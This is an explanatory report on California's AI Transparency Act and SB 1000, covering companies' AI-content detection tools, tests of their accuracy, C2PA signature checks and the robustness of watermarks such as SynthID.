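The thirteen companies were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the developer of the chatbot Grok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Indicator left out Anthropic because its models don't generate photorealistic images or video, although Gonzalez lists it among the companies the law covers.

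Indicator ran 243 tests. Its free summary gives the totals but doesn't identify the seven companies without a tool or the one whose detector got every image right. Only paying members can see the results for each company.

The totals don't show how many images each detector missed. A detector that missed one image out of 40 would be counted the same as one that missed 39. The other five detectors may not all have missed something, since an audio company's detector would have had no images to recognise. The samples were also small. Even if Indicator had used all 243 tests on the six existing detectors, each would have had only about 40. A detector that recognised all 40 files could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

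WITNESS had a stake in the subject, though that is little reason to doubt a count of missing tools. *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS's list of its policy submissions, records that it supported SB 1000 in August 2026, and in an earlier submission it drew on its leadership role in C2PA.

### Companies without a tool

Indicator wrote that the seven companies were in "seeming contravention" of their legal obligations. The hedge was sensible because it was not certain that the law applied to all of them.

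In August 2026 the Act still applied only to a provider whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Indicator checked whether companies met this threshold using website traffic estimates from two commercial services, Semrush and Similarweb. The exact figure hardly matters for Google or OpenAI, but it could for a smaller company. Website traffic includes some people who only look at prices and never generate anything, and it may leave out people who use the system through a phone app or another company's software. TikTok is an unusual case because its enormous audience is not the same as the audience for its AI features.

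The word "dedicated" also leaves some doubt. The 2024 law required a tool but did not say it needed its own website. In August, most people could check for Google's watermark only through other Google products, such as its chatbot, Gemini. A company that relied on Content Credentials might have referred users to a general program that reads them. Either arrangement could have satisfied the law if it performed all the functions in the tool section, but a strict count of dedicated tools would exclude it.

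Even so, probably not all seven had such an excuse. Newsom had signed the law almost two years earlier, and AB 853 had given companies seven extra months to prepare.

Asking a provider's chatbot whether AI made a picture is no substitute for using a tool that reads marks. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes making a picture with Grok and then asking Grok, from a different account, whether AI had made it. Grok answered that an image generator almost certainly had, and gave Flux and Midjourney as examples. It did not mention itself, so it failed to answer the Act's question of whether the provider's own system made the picture. Grok also called an AI-made picture of Elon Musk at a White House dinner authentic. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence to decide.

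### How the existing tools worked

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, surveyed the detectors available to newsrooms in summer 2026. Its survey, EBU (2026), covers four companies whose public tools look for marks from their own systems. The table combines the survey's findings with details from OpenAI's pages.

| Tool | What it looks for | Media | How a user submits a file |
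|---|---|---|---|
| Google's check in the Gemini app | SynthID watermark; Content Credentials | Images and video | Upload to a chat and ask |
| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID watermark and Content Credentials from OpenAI | Images and audio; PDFs as of November 2026 | Upload; an API as of November 2026 |
| Meta's detector (preview) | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video and audio | Upload or paste a public web address |
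| TikTok's detector (preview) | Watermarks and Content Credentials from apps of its parent company, ByteDance | Images and video | Upload |

All four companies had built their tools to look for embedded marks, as if the narrow reading of the 2024 law were correct. Gemini adds a less predictable step after checking for the watermark, using "its own reasoning" to give the user more context, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

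OpenAI's page is the simplest. A user uploads one file, and the page reports Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. OpenAI recommends uploading the original export and, for audio, a clip of 10 to 60 seconds, because a very short clip may not contain enough of the watermark. The API is free up to a limit. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for a higher limit, but a business that wants to screen for fraud cannot.

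OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for programmers, says that the API returns "not_detected" if it finds nothing, and that this result does not establish where the file came from. TikTok similarly tells users that no detection tool is foolproof.

File size limits can be an obstacle, especially for video. The EBU lists limits of 100 MB for Google's detector, 50 MB for videos in Meta's, and 20 MB for images and 100 MB for videos in TikTok's. A journalist with a long, high-quality video might have to compress it before checking it, which could damage the watermark.

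Nvidia took a different approach with its Synthetic Video Detector, a classifier meant to work on videos from many companies' models. Nvidia offers the public only a demonstration version and intends the full service for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. The EBU also tried the demonstration and had mixed results, which is consistent with the poor scores of video classifiers in research tests.

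The EBU's survey does not include Adobe, Microsoft or ElevenLabs, which were all in Indicator's sample. OpenAI does say that watermark coverage varies by model and type of content for customers who use its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A picture made by an OpenAI model on Azure might therefore contain no watermark for OpenAI's checker to find.

### Tools that missed their own company's output

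Reuters had already shown in July that a detector could fail on images from its own company's generator. Meta had just released a preview of the detector and an image generator, Muse Image, which adds the Content Seal watermark to its output. Meta advertised that the watermark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots.

In a test for Reuters, Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, found that the detector missed some of Meta's images after cropping. Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, gives the figures. The tool recognised all 40 original images, but only 55% after the reporters had cropped them to a half or a third of their original size. (Yildirim also writes that it missed more than half of the cropped images, which does not match the 55%.)

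Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits but might be lost if someone cropped an image heavily. The reply is partly reasonable, because cutting away half or two thirds of a picture is a large edit. But people often crop this much to bring out one face in a crowd, and Meta had listed cropping among the changes that Content Seal would survive. The choice of test files also matters, because Meta's detector would have had a perfect score if the test had used only originals.

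Another weakness of Google's check in Gemini was that it gave inconsistent answers about the same image, which seems to have come from the chatbot and not the watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about an image of a crying woman that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the image contained markers showing that someone had manipulated it with Google's AI. In the third test, it answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

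The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found a more consistent error in July. When a user gave Gemini a file without a SynthID watermark and then a watermarked one in the same chat, Gemini reported no watermark in the second file. Several staff members reproduced this with different images and videos, even when the first file was an image and the second a video. Lead Stories suspected that the error arose because Google had put its detector inside a chatbot, whereas OpenAI offered a separate tool.

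That explanation is plausible. A language model has to call the detector, read its output and put the result into words for the user, all with the earlier conversation still in view. An error at any of these steps could produce a wrong answer even if the detector worked perfectly. The problem Lead Stories found is especially bad for a newsroom, because someone checking a series of pictures would naturally do it in one chat, and most of the pictures would have no watermark.

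Gemini could also make errors in the rest of its answer after correctly detecting a watermark. In October, Novak gave it an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and Ken Paxton, the Texas Attorney General, on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini correctly replied that the picture was "artificially generated or edited", but added that someone had inserted Grimace into a genuine photograph taken in Florida in March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph, but a reader who trusted the reply would have believed that Trump and Paxton had met there.

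### Tools that lacked a required function

A tool that recognised every file it accepted could still break the 2024 law if it did not accept a type of file that the company's system produced. The EBU found in the summer that OpenAI's tool did not accept video. Journalists were instead checking screenshots from videos, which might give a clue about the whole clip.

By November, OpenAI's help page listed Sora, its video generator, as discontinued. Closing the generator removes the need to check new videos, but old ones are still in circulation. According to the same page, OpenAI does not promise to mark API output from models it plans to retire soon, including two older image models and Sora 2, so its checker may not recognise that output.

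Google had a similar gap in August, but for audio. The EBU describes Gemini's public check as covering images and video. Google's separate detector portal could also read audio, but only invited testers could use it. When Google announced the portal in 2025, in *SynthID Detector*, it asked journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. A tool with a waiting list would be hard to describe as "publicly accessible", unless Google could show that the restriction protected its AI system from a demonstrable risk.

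The EBU mentions pasting a web address for only one of the four companies' tools, Meta's. OpenAI's page offers file uploads and does not mention web addresses. If Morgan Lewis was right that the 2024 law required a tool to accept both uploads and web addresses, a page that took only uploads did not comply, however well it recognised the files.

### Google's portal after September 30

In the largest change since August, Google opened its detector portal to everyone on October 7, 2026, a week after SB 1000 took effect. Kohli (2026) announced it that day in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account and can then upload images, video or audio in 20 file formats.

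The portal finds SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and South Korea's Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple's watermarks is coming soon. Users can now check for all four companies' watermarks with one upload, which partly answers Alan Kyle's complaint about having to try one website after another. But pictures from Meta, which uses a different watermark, and from Grok still need other tools.

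Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, uses the portal's FAQ to explain its results. If the portal detects a watermark, an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. That wording does not identify which of the four companies' models did so. For video and audio, the portal also marks the segments that contain the watermark, which could help when someone has inserted a short AI-made clip into a genuine recording.

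The portal's negative results make a stronger claim than OpenAI's. When Novak uploaded his Grok picture, the portal reported that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner" and that the picture might have come from a company outside the partnership, or from a partner before it adopted SynthID. The "unlikely" was right in this case, but it would be too confident for a small, heavily compressed screenshot, so OpenAI's practice of drawing no conclusion is safer. Google does warn elsewhere on the site that heavy editing can degrade the signal.

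The portal also has daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software, so it cannot substitute for the API that the 2024 law required.

### Real photographs that Google's tool flagged

Later in October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported the opposite error. Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

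The detector may have been right about at least one of the five, despite what the politicians said. Someone on their staff might have retouched a photograph with one of Google's AI tools without mentioning it, and the detector would then have correctly found a watermark. But Google's decision to change the detector suggests that the investigation found a real problem.

Google tells the portal's users that, in very rare cases, the system can detect a watermark in a file that never had one. Rijo reports that Google receives a million verification requests a day across its products. At that volume, if nearly all the files checked were unmarked and the detector were wrong about one in 10,000 of them, it would wrongly flag about 100 files a day.

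## What did SB 1000 change in the tool duty, and why?

SB 1000 renamed the tool and rewrote most of the rules about the marks it reads, but barely changed its main task. A provider's tool must still let a user assess whether the provider's system created or altered a file. The only new words in that requirement are "except by minor modification".

The table compares the wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) with the final text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters.

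| Subject | 2024 law | SB 1000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool | Changed |
| Main task | Let a user assess whether the provider's system created or altered content | The same, "except by minor modification" | Kept, with an exception |
| Price, uploads and web addresses, user feedback | Free tool; upload or web address; provider collects feedback | The same | Kept |
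| Output | Any system provenance data the tool detects | The same words, with a narrower definition of provenance data | Changed by definition |
| Personal information and limits on access | Stricter on output, looser on access limits for security only | New rules on consent, data handling and misuse | Changed |
| Another company's tool | No provision | Allowed on conditions | Added |
| Content that needs a latent disclosure | Content the system created | Content the system created or altered, except by minor modification | Changed |
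| Link between mark and tool | Mark is "detectable by" the tool | Mark is "compatible with" the tool | Changed |
| Technical feasibility | Limits two parts of the latent disclosure duty | Limits the whole latent disclosure duty | Changed |
| Option of a visible label | Provider must offer it | No requirement | Deleted |

### Small edits and generated pictures

SB 1000 lists eight kinds of minor modification: changes to brightness, contrast or colour; sharpening; saturating; file resizing; scaling; cropping; file format conversions; and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". If an AI system makes only these changes to a file, its provider doesn't have to mark the result, and the tool doesn't have to help anyone recognise it.

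If a photographer uses an AI system only to remove the grain from a night picture of a real flooded tunnel, the picture falls outside both duties, because a camera recorded the scene and the system only denoised it. There is a small doubt because the words "in audio" might limit the whole phrase to sound. But denoising an audio recording and removing its background noise are nearly the same thing, so "denoising" probably covers photographs too. There would be no doubt if the system had only sharpened or brightened the picture.

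If an AI system generates a picture of a flooded tunnel from a written prompt and someone later crops it, the duties still apply. The exception covers what the provider's system did to existing content, and here the system created the content. The user's later edits make no difference. Meta, for example, could not defend a detector that misses cropped copies of images its system generated by pointing out that cropping is on the list.

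Blurring a licence plate is not on the list, so a real photograph that ChatGPT edits this way is still "altered". The tool must still cover such a picture, and SB 1000 now requires the provider to mark it too. The mark must also convey whether the system created or altered the content, which partly makes up for the August 2024 deletion of the requirement to show which parts of a file were AI-made. A user can now learn that ChatGPT altered a photograph, but not that it changed only a licence plate. The Act doesn't define the difference between altering content and creating it.

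The list sorts edits by type, regardless of their effect. Cropping can cut a rescue boat out of a flood photograph, and a change of colour can turn a clear river brown. "Scaling" might include AI enlargement, in which software adds detail that was not in the original. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, liked the general idea of the exception but asked for more specific descriptions of the editing techniques, according to the Senate privacy committee's April analysis. The June 9 draft partly met this request by removing "resampling" and changing "resizing" and "format conversions" to "file resizing" and "file format conversions", but it kept "scaling" unchanged.

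Providers may also find it hard to know whether an edit was minor. A generative model asked to brighten a photograph may redraw the whole picture and change small details. The simplest policy is to mark everything the system returns, which the Act allows. But that would leave AI marks on many real photographs, and it would not stop users from running a genuine picture through an AI system just to get a watermark on it.

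### What now counts as provenance data

Under the 2024 law, provenance data meant data of any format in a file or its metadata, included to verify the file's authenticity, origin or modification history. SB 1000 limits the term to information in a format that complies with, or is interoperable with, "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body".

This changes the tool duty indirectly. The tool must output the system provenance data it detects. Because system provenance data is a type of provenance data, a narrower definition of provenance data also narrows what the tool must output.

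A generated picture can have both Content Credentials and a watermark in its maker's own format. Under the 2024 law, a tool that detected either had to output the system information it found there. Under SB 1000, the requirement clearly covers the Content Credentials, since C2PA's specification is the obvious example of what the definition describes, although the Act doesn't name it. The requirement may not cover the watermark. If a screenshot strips the Content Credentials and leaves only the watermark, the tool might have no data that it must output. The provider would still have to let the user assess whether its system made the picture, so it could hardly hide that the tool had found its watermark. But a "yes" might be enough, without the system's version or the date.

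The definition also joins origin and the history of modifications with an "and". This wording is probably loose drafting, since a newly generated picture has no modifications to report. But a very strict reader could argue that a mark holding only the provider's name is not provenance data in any format, because it includes no history.

The Legislature changed the definition mainly because of the Act's rules for large platforms. AB 853 required those platforms to look for provenance data in standard formats from January 2027, but the 2024 law counted providers' marks as provenance data whatever their format. The Senate privacy committee said the new definition would align the whole Act and make sure that platforms were "deciphering such information". The tool's narrower output requirement looks like a side effect of this change.

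The Act's marking and tool duties still don't match exactly. A provider's mark must comply with or be interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards", a phrase that leaves out the standards-setting body. A format that one company invented and the industry came to recognise might therefore satisfy the marking duty without counting as provenance data.

### From "detectable by" to "compatible with"

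The clause that ties the mark to the tool went through more changes than any other part of the tool duty. The drafts on CalMatters show how it developed:

| Version | Link between the mark and the provider's tool | Industry standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Mark must be detectable by the tool | Mark must be consistent with widely accepted standards |
| February 9, 2026 | Mark must be detectable by the tool only if it does not follow widely accepted standards | No separate requirement |
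| March 26, 2026 | Mark must be detectable by the tool | Mark must comply or be interoperable with widely accepted standards |
| June 9, 2026, and final law | Mark must be compatible with the tool | Mark must comply or be interoperable with widely recognized standards |

The February version would have allowed a provider to offer a tool that could not read the provider's own marks, and it made following a standard optional. There was some logic to this, since anyone can check a mark that follows an open standard with a general reader, so it matters less whether the provider's own tool can. But it fit poorly with a bill meant to bring marks into line with standards. The March draft reversed both choices. It also brought back the old name, "AI detection tool", in this one clause, presumably because somebody had copied the wording from the 2024 law.

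"Compatible" is a weaker word than "detectable". A detectable mark is one the tool will find, whereas a compatible mark only has to be of a type the tool can read. The difference could matter when heavy compression has left a file's watermark too faint to find, because the watermarking method and the tool are still compatible. A prosecutor suing over that failure would probably have to rely instead on the clause that requires the mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with.

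The drafters may instead have made the change simply to use the same word in two places. The June draft was also the first to let a provider send users to another company's tool, and it required that tool to be "compatible with" the provider's latent disclosures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went through the June amendments clause by clause but did not mention this change.

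### Where technical feasibility matters

The 2024 law required the latent mark to convey its details only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and to be permanent only as far as was feasible. Neither qualifier applied to the requirements that the tool be able to detect the mark and that the mark follow industry standards.

SB 1000 moved the qualifier to the start of the marking duty, so it now covers everything that follows, including whether the provider has to embed a mark at all. This is a real change, although the Assembly committee called it a clarification. It helps providers in most respects, but the bill also removed the words "and reasonable", which may hurt them. It is now harder for a provider to argue that adding a version number is possible but unreasonable, perhaps because of the cost.

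The section on the tool still has no feasibility qualifier, and the gap between the marking duty and the tool duty has widened. Suppose an AI system produces a half-second sound effect, too short to hold a reliable watermark, in a file format with no room for metadata. If marking it isn't feasible, the provider can leave it unmarked. Someone then uploads the clip to the provider's tool. If the tool only has to look for marks, it reports that it found none and the provider has complied. If the tool has to help the user recognise the provider's output by any means, the provider needs a classifier or a record of past output, and it can't plead that neither works well enough on so short a clip.

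Becker seems to have thought that companies could meet all of the duties. At a news conference on August 3, he said that the long wait before the law took effect was meant to make sure its requirements were "technically feasible", and that companies would now be expected to comply (Piedmont Exedra, *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, 2026). His view is easy to accept for a tool that reads marks, but research results suggest it is wrong for a tool that has to recognise lightly edited photographs without any marks.

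### The reasons on record

Most of the reasons legislators gave for SB 1000 concern the marks. Becker's written statement, which committee staff reprinted with few changes from April to August, never mentions the accuracy of detection tools. The August tests of those tools couldn't have prompted the change, because the new name was in the first draft in February and the tool section reached its final wording on June 9, almost two months before the duty enacted in 2024 took effect.

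Becker argued that provenance technology had advanced since 2024, so the law no longer described the leading methods accurately. He added that some ways of marking content were still in their "nascency" and could not yet withstand compression, added noise, file conversion or deliberate spoofing. This is true, and it explains the broader feasibility qualifier. But it is a strange argument for relying on latent marks alone, since compression and file conversion tend to destroy latent marks in particular.

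Becker's argument about standards is better. Large platforms will only be required to read marks that follow widely adopted specifications. If a provider invented its own method, its files would technically carry a disclosure, but the platforms would not read it or tell their users about it. He warned that this could produce a "fragmented ecosystem".

Becker overstated one part of the problem when he said that SB 942 did not require embedded information to be consistent with widely adopted standards. SB 942 did require the mark itself to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". Becker may have meant that this phrase was vaguer than the one in AB 853, which refers to specifications from an established standards-setting body. That would have been a fair criticism, although the replacement phrase about "widely recognized" standards is hardly more precise.

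The Legislature takes a similar position in its formal findings, in section 1 of the bill. It describes provenance technology as still developing and concludes that legislation should be "adaptive and technologically agnostic". It also calls for the adoption of widely accepted technical standards. These aims conflict somewhat, because a law that ties provenance data to standard formats is not neutral towards a new method that no standards body has adopted yet.

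Staff in both houses presented the bill as a cleanup. The Senate privacy committee wrote that it came out of "many stakeholder conversations" and would "clean up" the Act. In August, Senator Josh Becker's office said the bill was also meant to make the Act work better with emerging international standards. Becker had been in contact with officials helping to write the European Union's code of practice on the subject.

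The bill met little resistance. Because of its urgency clause, it needed a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the Senate's 40 votes. The Senate passed it 33 to 1 on May 19. The Assembly passed an amended version 72 to 0 on August 25, and the Senate accepted the amendments 40 to 0 two days later. The last round of amendments, on August 21, dealt with assistive technology, licensees and penalties and did not change the tool section. Staff recorded no organisation as opposing the bill, although several had asked for changes.

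### The end of the visible label option

The most disputed deletion was the duty to offer users the option of a visible or audible label that clearly and conspicuously identified the content as AI-generated.

Becker objected that visible labels create a "binary signal". People who see labels on some pictures may assume that labelled pictures are suspect and unlabelled ones are authentic, and either assumption can be wrong. The Senate privacy committee added that labels would be easy to spoof. In the section 1 findings, the Legislature also considered contradictions between a file's visible and latent disclosures harmful to trust in both the content and the people shown in it.

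In its letter, ForensicVB LLC, a company that supported the bill, passed on reports that people who trade child sexual abuse material on the dark web were labelling real images "AI-generated" in the hope that investigators would turn to other files first. If the reports are true, this is a serious problem, but these offenders add the labels themselves and can keep doing so whether or not ChatGPT offers its users a caption. An official-looking label might make the trick more convincing, as might a genuine latent mark, which an offender could get by running a real image through an AI system that would process it.

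TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 942 for a time in 2024, also welcomed the deletion. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, the group praised the bill for putting latent disclosures ahead of "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". "Unfeasible" is a surprising word here, because a caption in the corner of a picture is about the easiest kind of disclosure to add. A caption that nobody can crop out is harder to make, but the 2024 law required that only to the extent it was feasible.

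CITED wanted to keep the visible label option, arguing that a visible label is the quickest and most accessible way for a consumer to learn where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases its usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It also noted that Washington State had just passed a similar law that includes visible labels. The CalMatters page lists CITED and TechNet simply as supporters of SB 1000, but the committee analyses record both as supporting it only if amended.

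CITED is right that few people will upload a picture to a checking tool before they believe it, but its case is weakened by the fact that the label was optional. Someone who makes a fake flood picture to frighten people won't choose to label it, so labels would have appeared mainly on pictures whose makers had nothing to hide. This makes Becker's worry more serious than it would be under a mandatory scheme, because the files that most needed labels would be the least likely to have them. A latent mark at least doesn't depend on the user's choice.

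But much of Becker's objection also applies to latent marks. A checking tool that finds no mark can falsely reassure people, just as a picture without a caption can, unless the provider words the result carefully. SB 1000 has no rule about that wording.

Providers can still offer visible labels, but they no longer have to, so the tool matters more. Until the platforms' duties begin, the Act guarantees ordinary people no other way to find out what a latent disclosure contains.

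### Does the new name settle what the tool must do?

The 2024 law left open whether a tool only had to look for the provider's marks or also had to recognise the provider's output once the marks were gone. The new name, "disclosure verification tool", suggests the first, narrower reading, because a file that has lost its marks has no disclosure left to check. The findings refer to letting consumers "verify the provenance of content" and never mention detection.

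Several people involved understood the Act in this way. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that backed the bill, described the new name as a shift from "passive detection" to embedded disclosure. The Piedmont Exedra reported similar comments at the August news conference from Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that helps verify digital content. Katz said that generating software would record what it did, and other tools could then confirm the record was there without trying to detect AI in the content itself. He was describing his own company's approach, so he is not neutral. But Senator Josh Becker hosted the news conference, and his office also wrote of public tools that "inspect" provenance information.

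The clause on other companies' tools may be better evidence than the name. A provider can meet its duty by directing users to an outside tool that is compatible with its latent disclosures. An outside company normally wouldn't have the provider's records or access to its model, so in most cases its tool could do little more than read those disclosures. If that is enough for an outside tool, it is hard to see why the provider's own tool should have to do more. The clause isn't conclusive, because the outside tool must also meet the section's other requirements, including the one about content the system "created or altered".

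That requirement is the main reason not to treat the question as settled. When the Legislature amended the sentence to add an exception for minor modifications, it could have changed the test to whether the content contains the provider's latent disclosure, but it didn't. The separate duty to output detected provenance data also remains, so the main textual arguments for the broad reading are as strong as they were in 2024.

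The drafting history also slightly supports the broad reading. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 942 described a tool that let a person "query the covered provider" about how much of some content its system had created. A provider could answer such a query from its own records, whether or not the content carried a mark. The Legislature later dropped the word "query", so this is weak evidence of what the final sentence means.

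It is also unclear how much can be inferred from the name. An early draft of SB 942 defined "AI detection tool" only as the tool that section 22757.2 required, so the name was a label for whatever that section said. SB 1000 doesn't define "disclosure verification tool" at all. The final text twice says "AI disclosure verification tool", which may be left over from replacing "detection" in the old name without deleting "AI".

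Legislative staff did not treat the new name as a major change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection placed it among "various minor adjustments", not in its list of the bill's major changes. The Senate committee's staff kept using the old verb, writing that the tool "need not detect" content with only minor modifications. Morrison Foerster describes SB 1000 as replacing the Act's "core detection mechanism", but it too lists the duty to let users assess a file's origin as unchanged. On the day of the signing, the Governor of California promised that Californians would be able to "identify AI-generated material", which is more than either reading requires.

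A court would probably now accept the narrow reading. The case for it was already slightly stronger in 2024, and the new name, the word "compatible" and the clause on outside tools all strengthen it. A provider has a good argument that it complies if its tool reliably reads the provider's own marks and it tells users that a missing mark proves nothing. The provider most at risk is one that leaves a whole category of its output unmarked because marking is not feasible. It would have to persuade a court that a tool that can never find a mark in those files still "allows a user to assess" where they came from.

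## How well can a tool verify marks embedded in a file?

Software can check Content Credentials with near certainty if they are still in the file, but if only a watermark is left, it can detect that only with some probability. A provider's tool may therefore give quite different results for two copies of the same picture.

### Checking a signed record

C2PA (2026) sets out the checks in version 2.3 of its technical specification, dated January 5. Software can run them in any order, but they are easiest to follow if we start with the record and work outwards. The example here is ChatGPT's picture of the flooded tunnel.

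A file that several programs have edited may hold a chain of records, so the checker looks for the newest one. It confirms that the record has the right format and contains the required statements, including one on whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. C2PA guidance gives the example of an AI-generated video, whose record lists the action "created" and a code for media from a trained algorithm. Recording the action suits SB 1000's requirement that the mark distinguish creation from alteration.

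The signer does not vouch for everything in the record. Signing software may add statements from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed, and the specification does not attribute those to the signer. A tool that displayed a user's text under OpenAI's name would mislead people even if the record were genuine.

The checker next verifies the signature. The record includes a certificate, a digital document that ties the signer's public key to a name. A certificate authority has signed this certificate, another authority may have vouched for the first, and the chain must end at an authority the checker already trusts. C2PA publishes a trust list of these authorities. The checker also tests whether the certificate was in force at the time of signing and whether its issuer has revoked it, perhaps because somebody stole the key. If the checker cannot reach the issuer's revocation service, the specification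 treats this as information to report, not as a failure, so a record signed with a stolen key could still pass.

The checker also compares the file's hash with the one in the record. C2PA calls this a "hard binding" because the hash matches only this exact file and not versions derived from it, such as a copy saved at slightly lower quality.

The checks can end in four ways:

| Result | What the checker found | What a user may conclude |
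|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record and file are intact, and the certificate leads to an authority on the trust list | The named signer made these statements about this exact file |
| Valid but untrusted | The record and file are intact, but the certificate does not lead to the list | Somebody signed the file, but the name may mean little |
| Invalid | The record is malformed, or somebody changed the record or the file after signing | The record is no longer reliable for this file |
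| Absent | There is no record | Nothing about the file's origin |

A software library for checking these records, documented on Docs.rs, returns "valid" when the integrity checks succeed and "trusted" only when the signer's certificate also traces back to the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate in any name, so a tool that displayed "valid" with a green tick would make signatures from unknown signers look more reliable than they are. Two tools that follow the specification can also give different results for the same file, because each may add other authorities to C2PA's list. The California Act does not specify which list a provider's tool should use.

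An "invalid" result may mean that someone tampered with the picture, but a website resizing it would produce the same result.

Even a trusted record can be incomplete. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that someone may modify a file without updating its record, and that a later signer may then add a new record covering the modified version. The file passes verification even though its recorded history omits the modification.

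The reliability of the statements also depends on where the software signed them. In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues consider records from a well-run data centre the most dependable, because the owner of an ordinary PC can alter almost any program on it, including the one that writes the record. For this reason, C2PA's certification programme now assigns security levels to signing certificates. There is not yet an agreed way to show these levels to the public.

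### Detecting a watermark

A watermark detector produces a score, whereas a signature check either passes or fails. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's system watermarks pictures. After an AI model generates a picture, a separate neural network called an encoder changes the pixels very slightly. A second network, the decoder, has learned to recognise those changes. It uses only the submitted file, without the unmarked original or the user's prompt, and gives the file a higher score the more strongly it detects the watermark's pattern.

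The provider then has to choose a threshold, and faces the same trade-off between misses and false positives as with a classifier. A badly compressed watermarked picture may score only slightly higher than an unmarked picture that happens to resemble a marked one.

To compare watermarks fairly, researchers fix the false-positive rate and measure what share of marked files each detector finds. Gowal and colleagues fixed it at 0.1%, or one unmarked picture in 1,000. That rate is reasonable for a comparison but too high for a popular public tool, because at Google's volume of a million requests a day it could produce up to 1,000 false positives daily. A provider that set a stricter threshold would find a somewhat smaller share of marked files than the detectors did in the tests.

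A stronger watermark is easier to detect, but at some point people can see it. Gowal and colleagues showed human raters 1,000 generated pictures with and without each of several watermarks, and collected 10,000 ratings for each method. StegaStamp, an older method that withstands many kinds of damage, left the most visible flaws, and SynthID left the fewest. A watermark that holds more data is also harder to keep both invisible and durable.

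### How many watermarks survive everyday changes

The main test in *SynthID-Image* used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, which the researchers applied at random strengths and then at the most severe strength in their chosen range. They tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners. The results may therefore be a better guide to the watermark in OpenAI's pictures than to the one in Google's own.

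The detector found 99.98% of SynthID-O watermarks when the alterations varied randomly in strength. The table shows the harder test, with every alteration at its most severe. Compression fits best under "quality" and cropping under "spatial".

| Watermark | Quality | Spatial | Combinations | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| WAM (Meta) | 99.4% | 76% | 56% | 83% |
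| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 99.98% | 52% | 31% | 77% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 15–16% | 27–28% | 67% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 76–77% | 50% | 7–8% | 60% |

Compression alone did little harm to most of these watermarks. Spatial changes, such as shifting or cropping the picture, did much more, probably because the detectors were trained to find a pattern in a particular place. Combinations of changes did the most harm to most methods. They are also the most realistic test, since someone who crops a picture usually saves and shares it too.

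SynthID-O's results are impressive, but its developers produced them and also chose what counted as the most severe everyday alteration. That choice matters because detectors can miss many heavily altered images. In the Reuters test, Meta's detector recognised only 55% of heavily cropped pictures. This is close to VideoSeal's 52% in the spatial test, although Meta's Content Seal watermark may work differently from VideoSeal. An outside test of SynthID with equally large crops would be more informative than more precise figures from Google.

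The figures also cover only still photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, so they do not show how well a watermark survives when a platform re-encodes a video or a phone call compresses a voice. Young and colleagues add that robust watermarks are still lacking for pictures in pure black and white, such as scanned documents, and that detection errors increase with the number of watermarks in a file. A picture might pick up several watermarks if it passes through different companies' editing tools.

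### Using a watermark to recover a lost record

Some watermarks also hold a short string of bits, called a payload, which can identify a stored copy of Content Credentials that the file has lost. C2PA calls this link a "soft binding". Its specification does not allow a soft binding to replace the hash, because a watermark that survives editing cannot show that the file is unedited.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results for a file that started with Content Credentials, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, all in one of two situations. In the first, the file still has a signed record that passes every check. In the second, the record is gone, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. The second might occur if a website removed the metadata but left the image data untouched. A crop or a screenshot can never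 reach high confidence, however well its watermark survives, because the hash will not match.

Microsoft's researchers recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Their preference for results that depend on C2PA records is unsurprising, since Microsoft helped found C2PA, but it is also reasonable because people may place too much trust in a watermark result on its own.

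This advice is hard to reconcile with the California Act, however. A tool that found OpenAI's watermark in a cropped picture but did not report it would hardly let a user "assess whether" OpenAI's system had made the picture. If the watermark led to a stored record, the tool might also be withholding system provenance data that the Act requires it to output. A provider in California should instead use the fallback that Young and colleagues offer, which is to show weaker results but distinguish them clearly from stronger ones.

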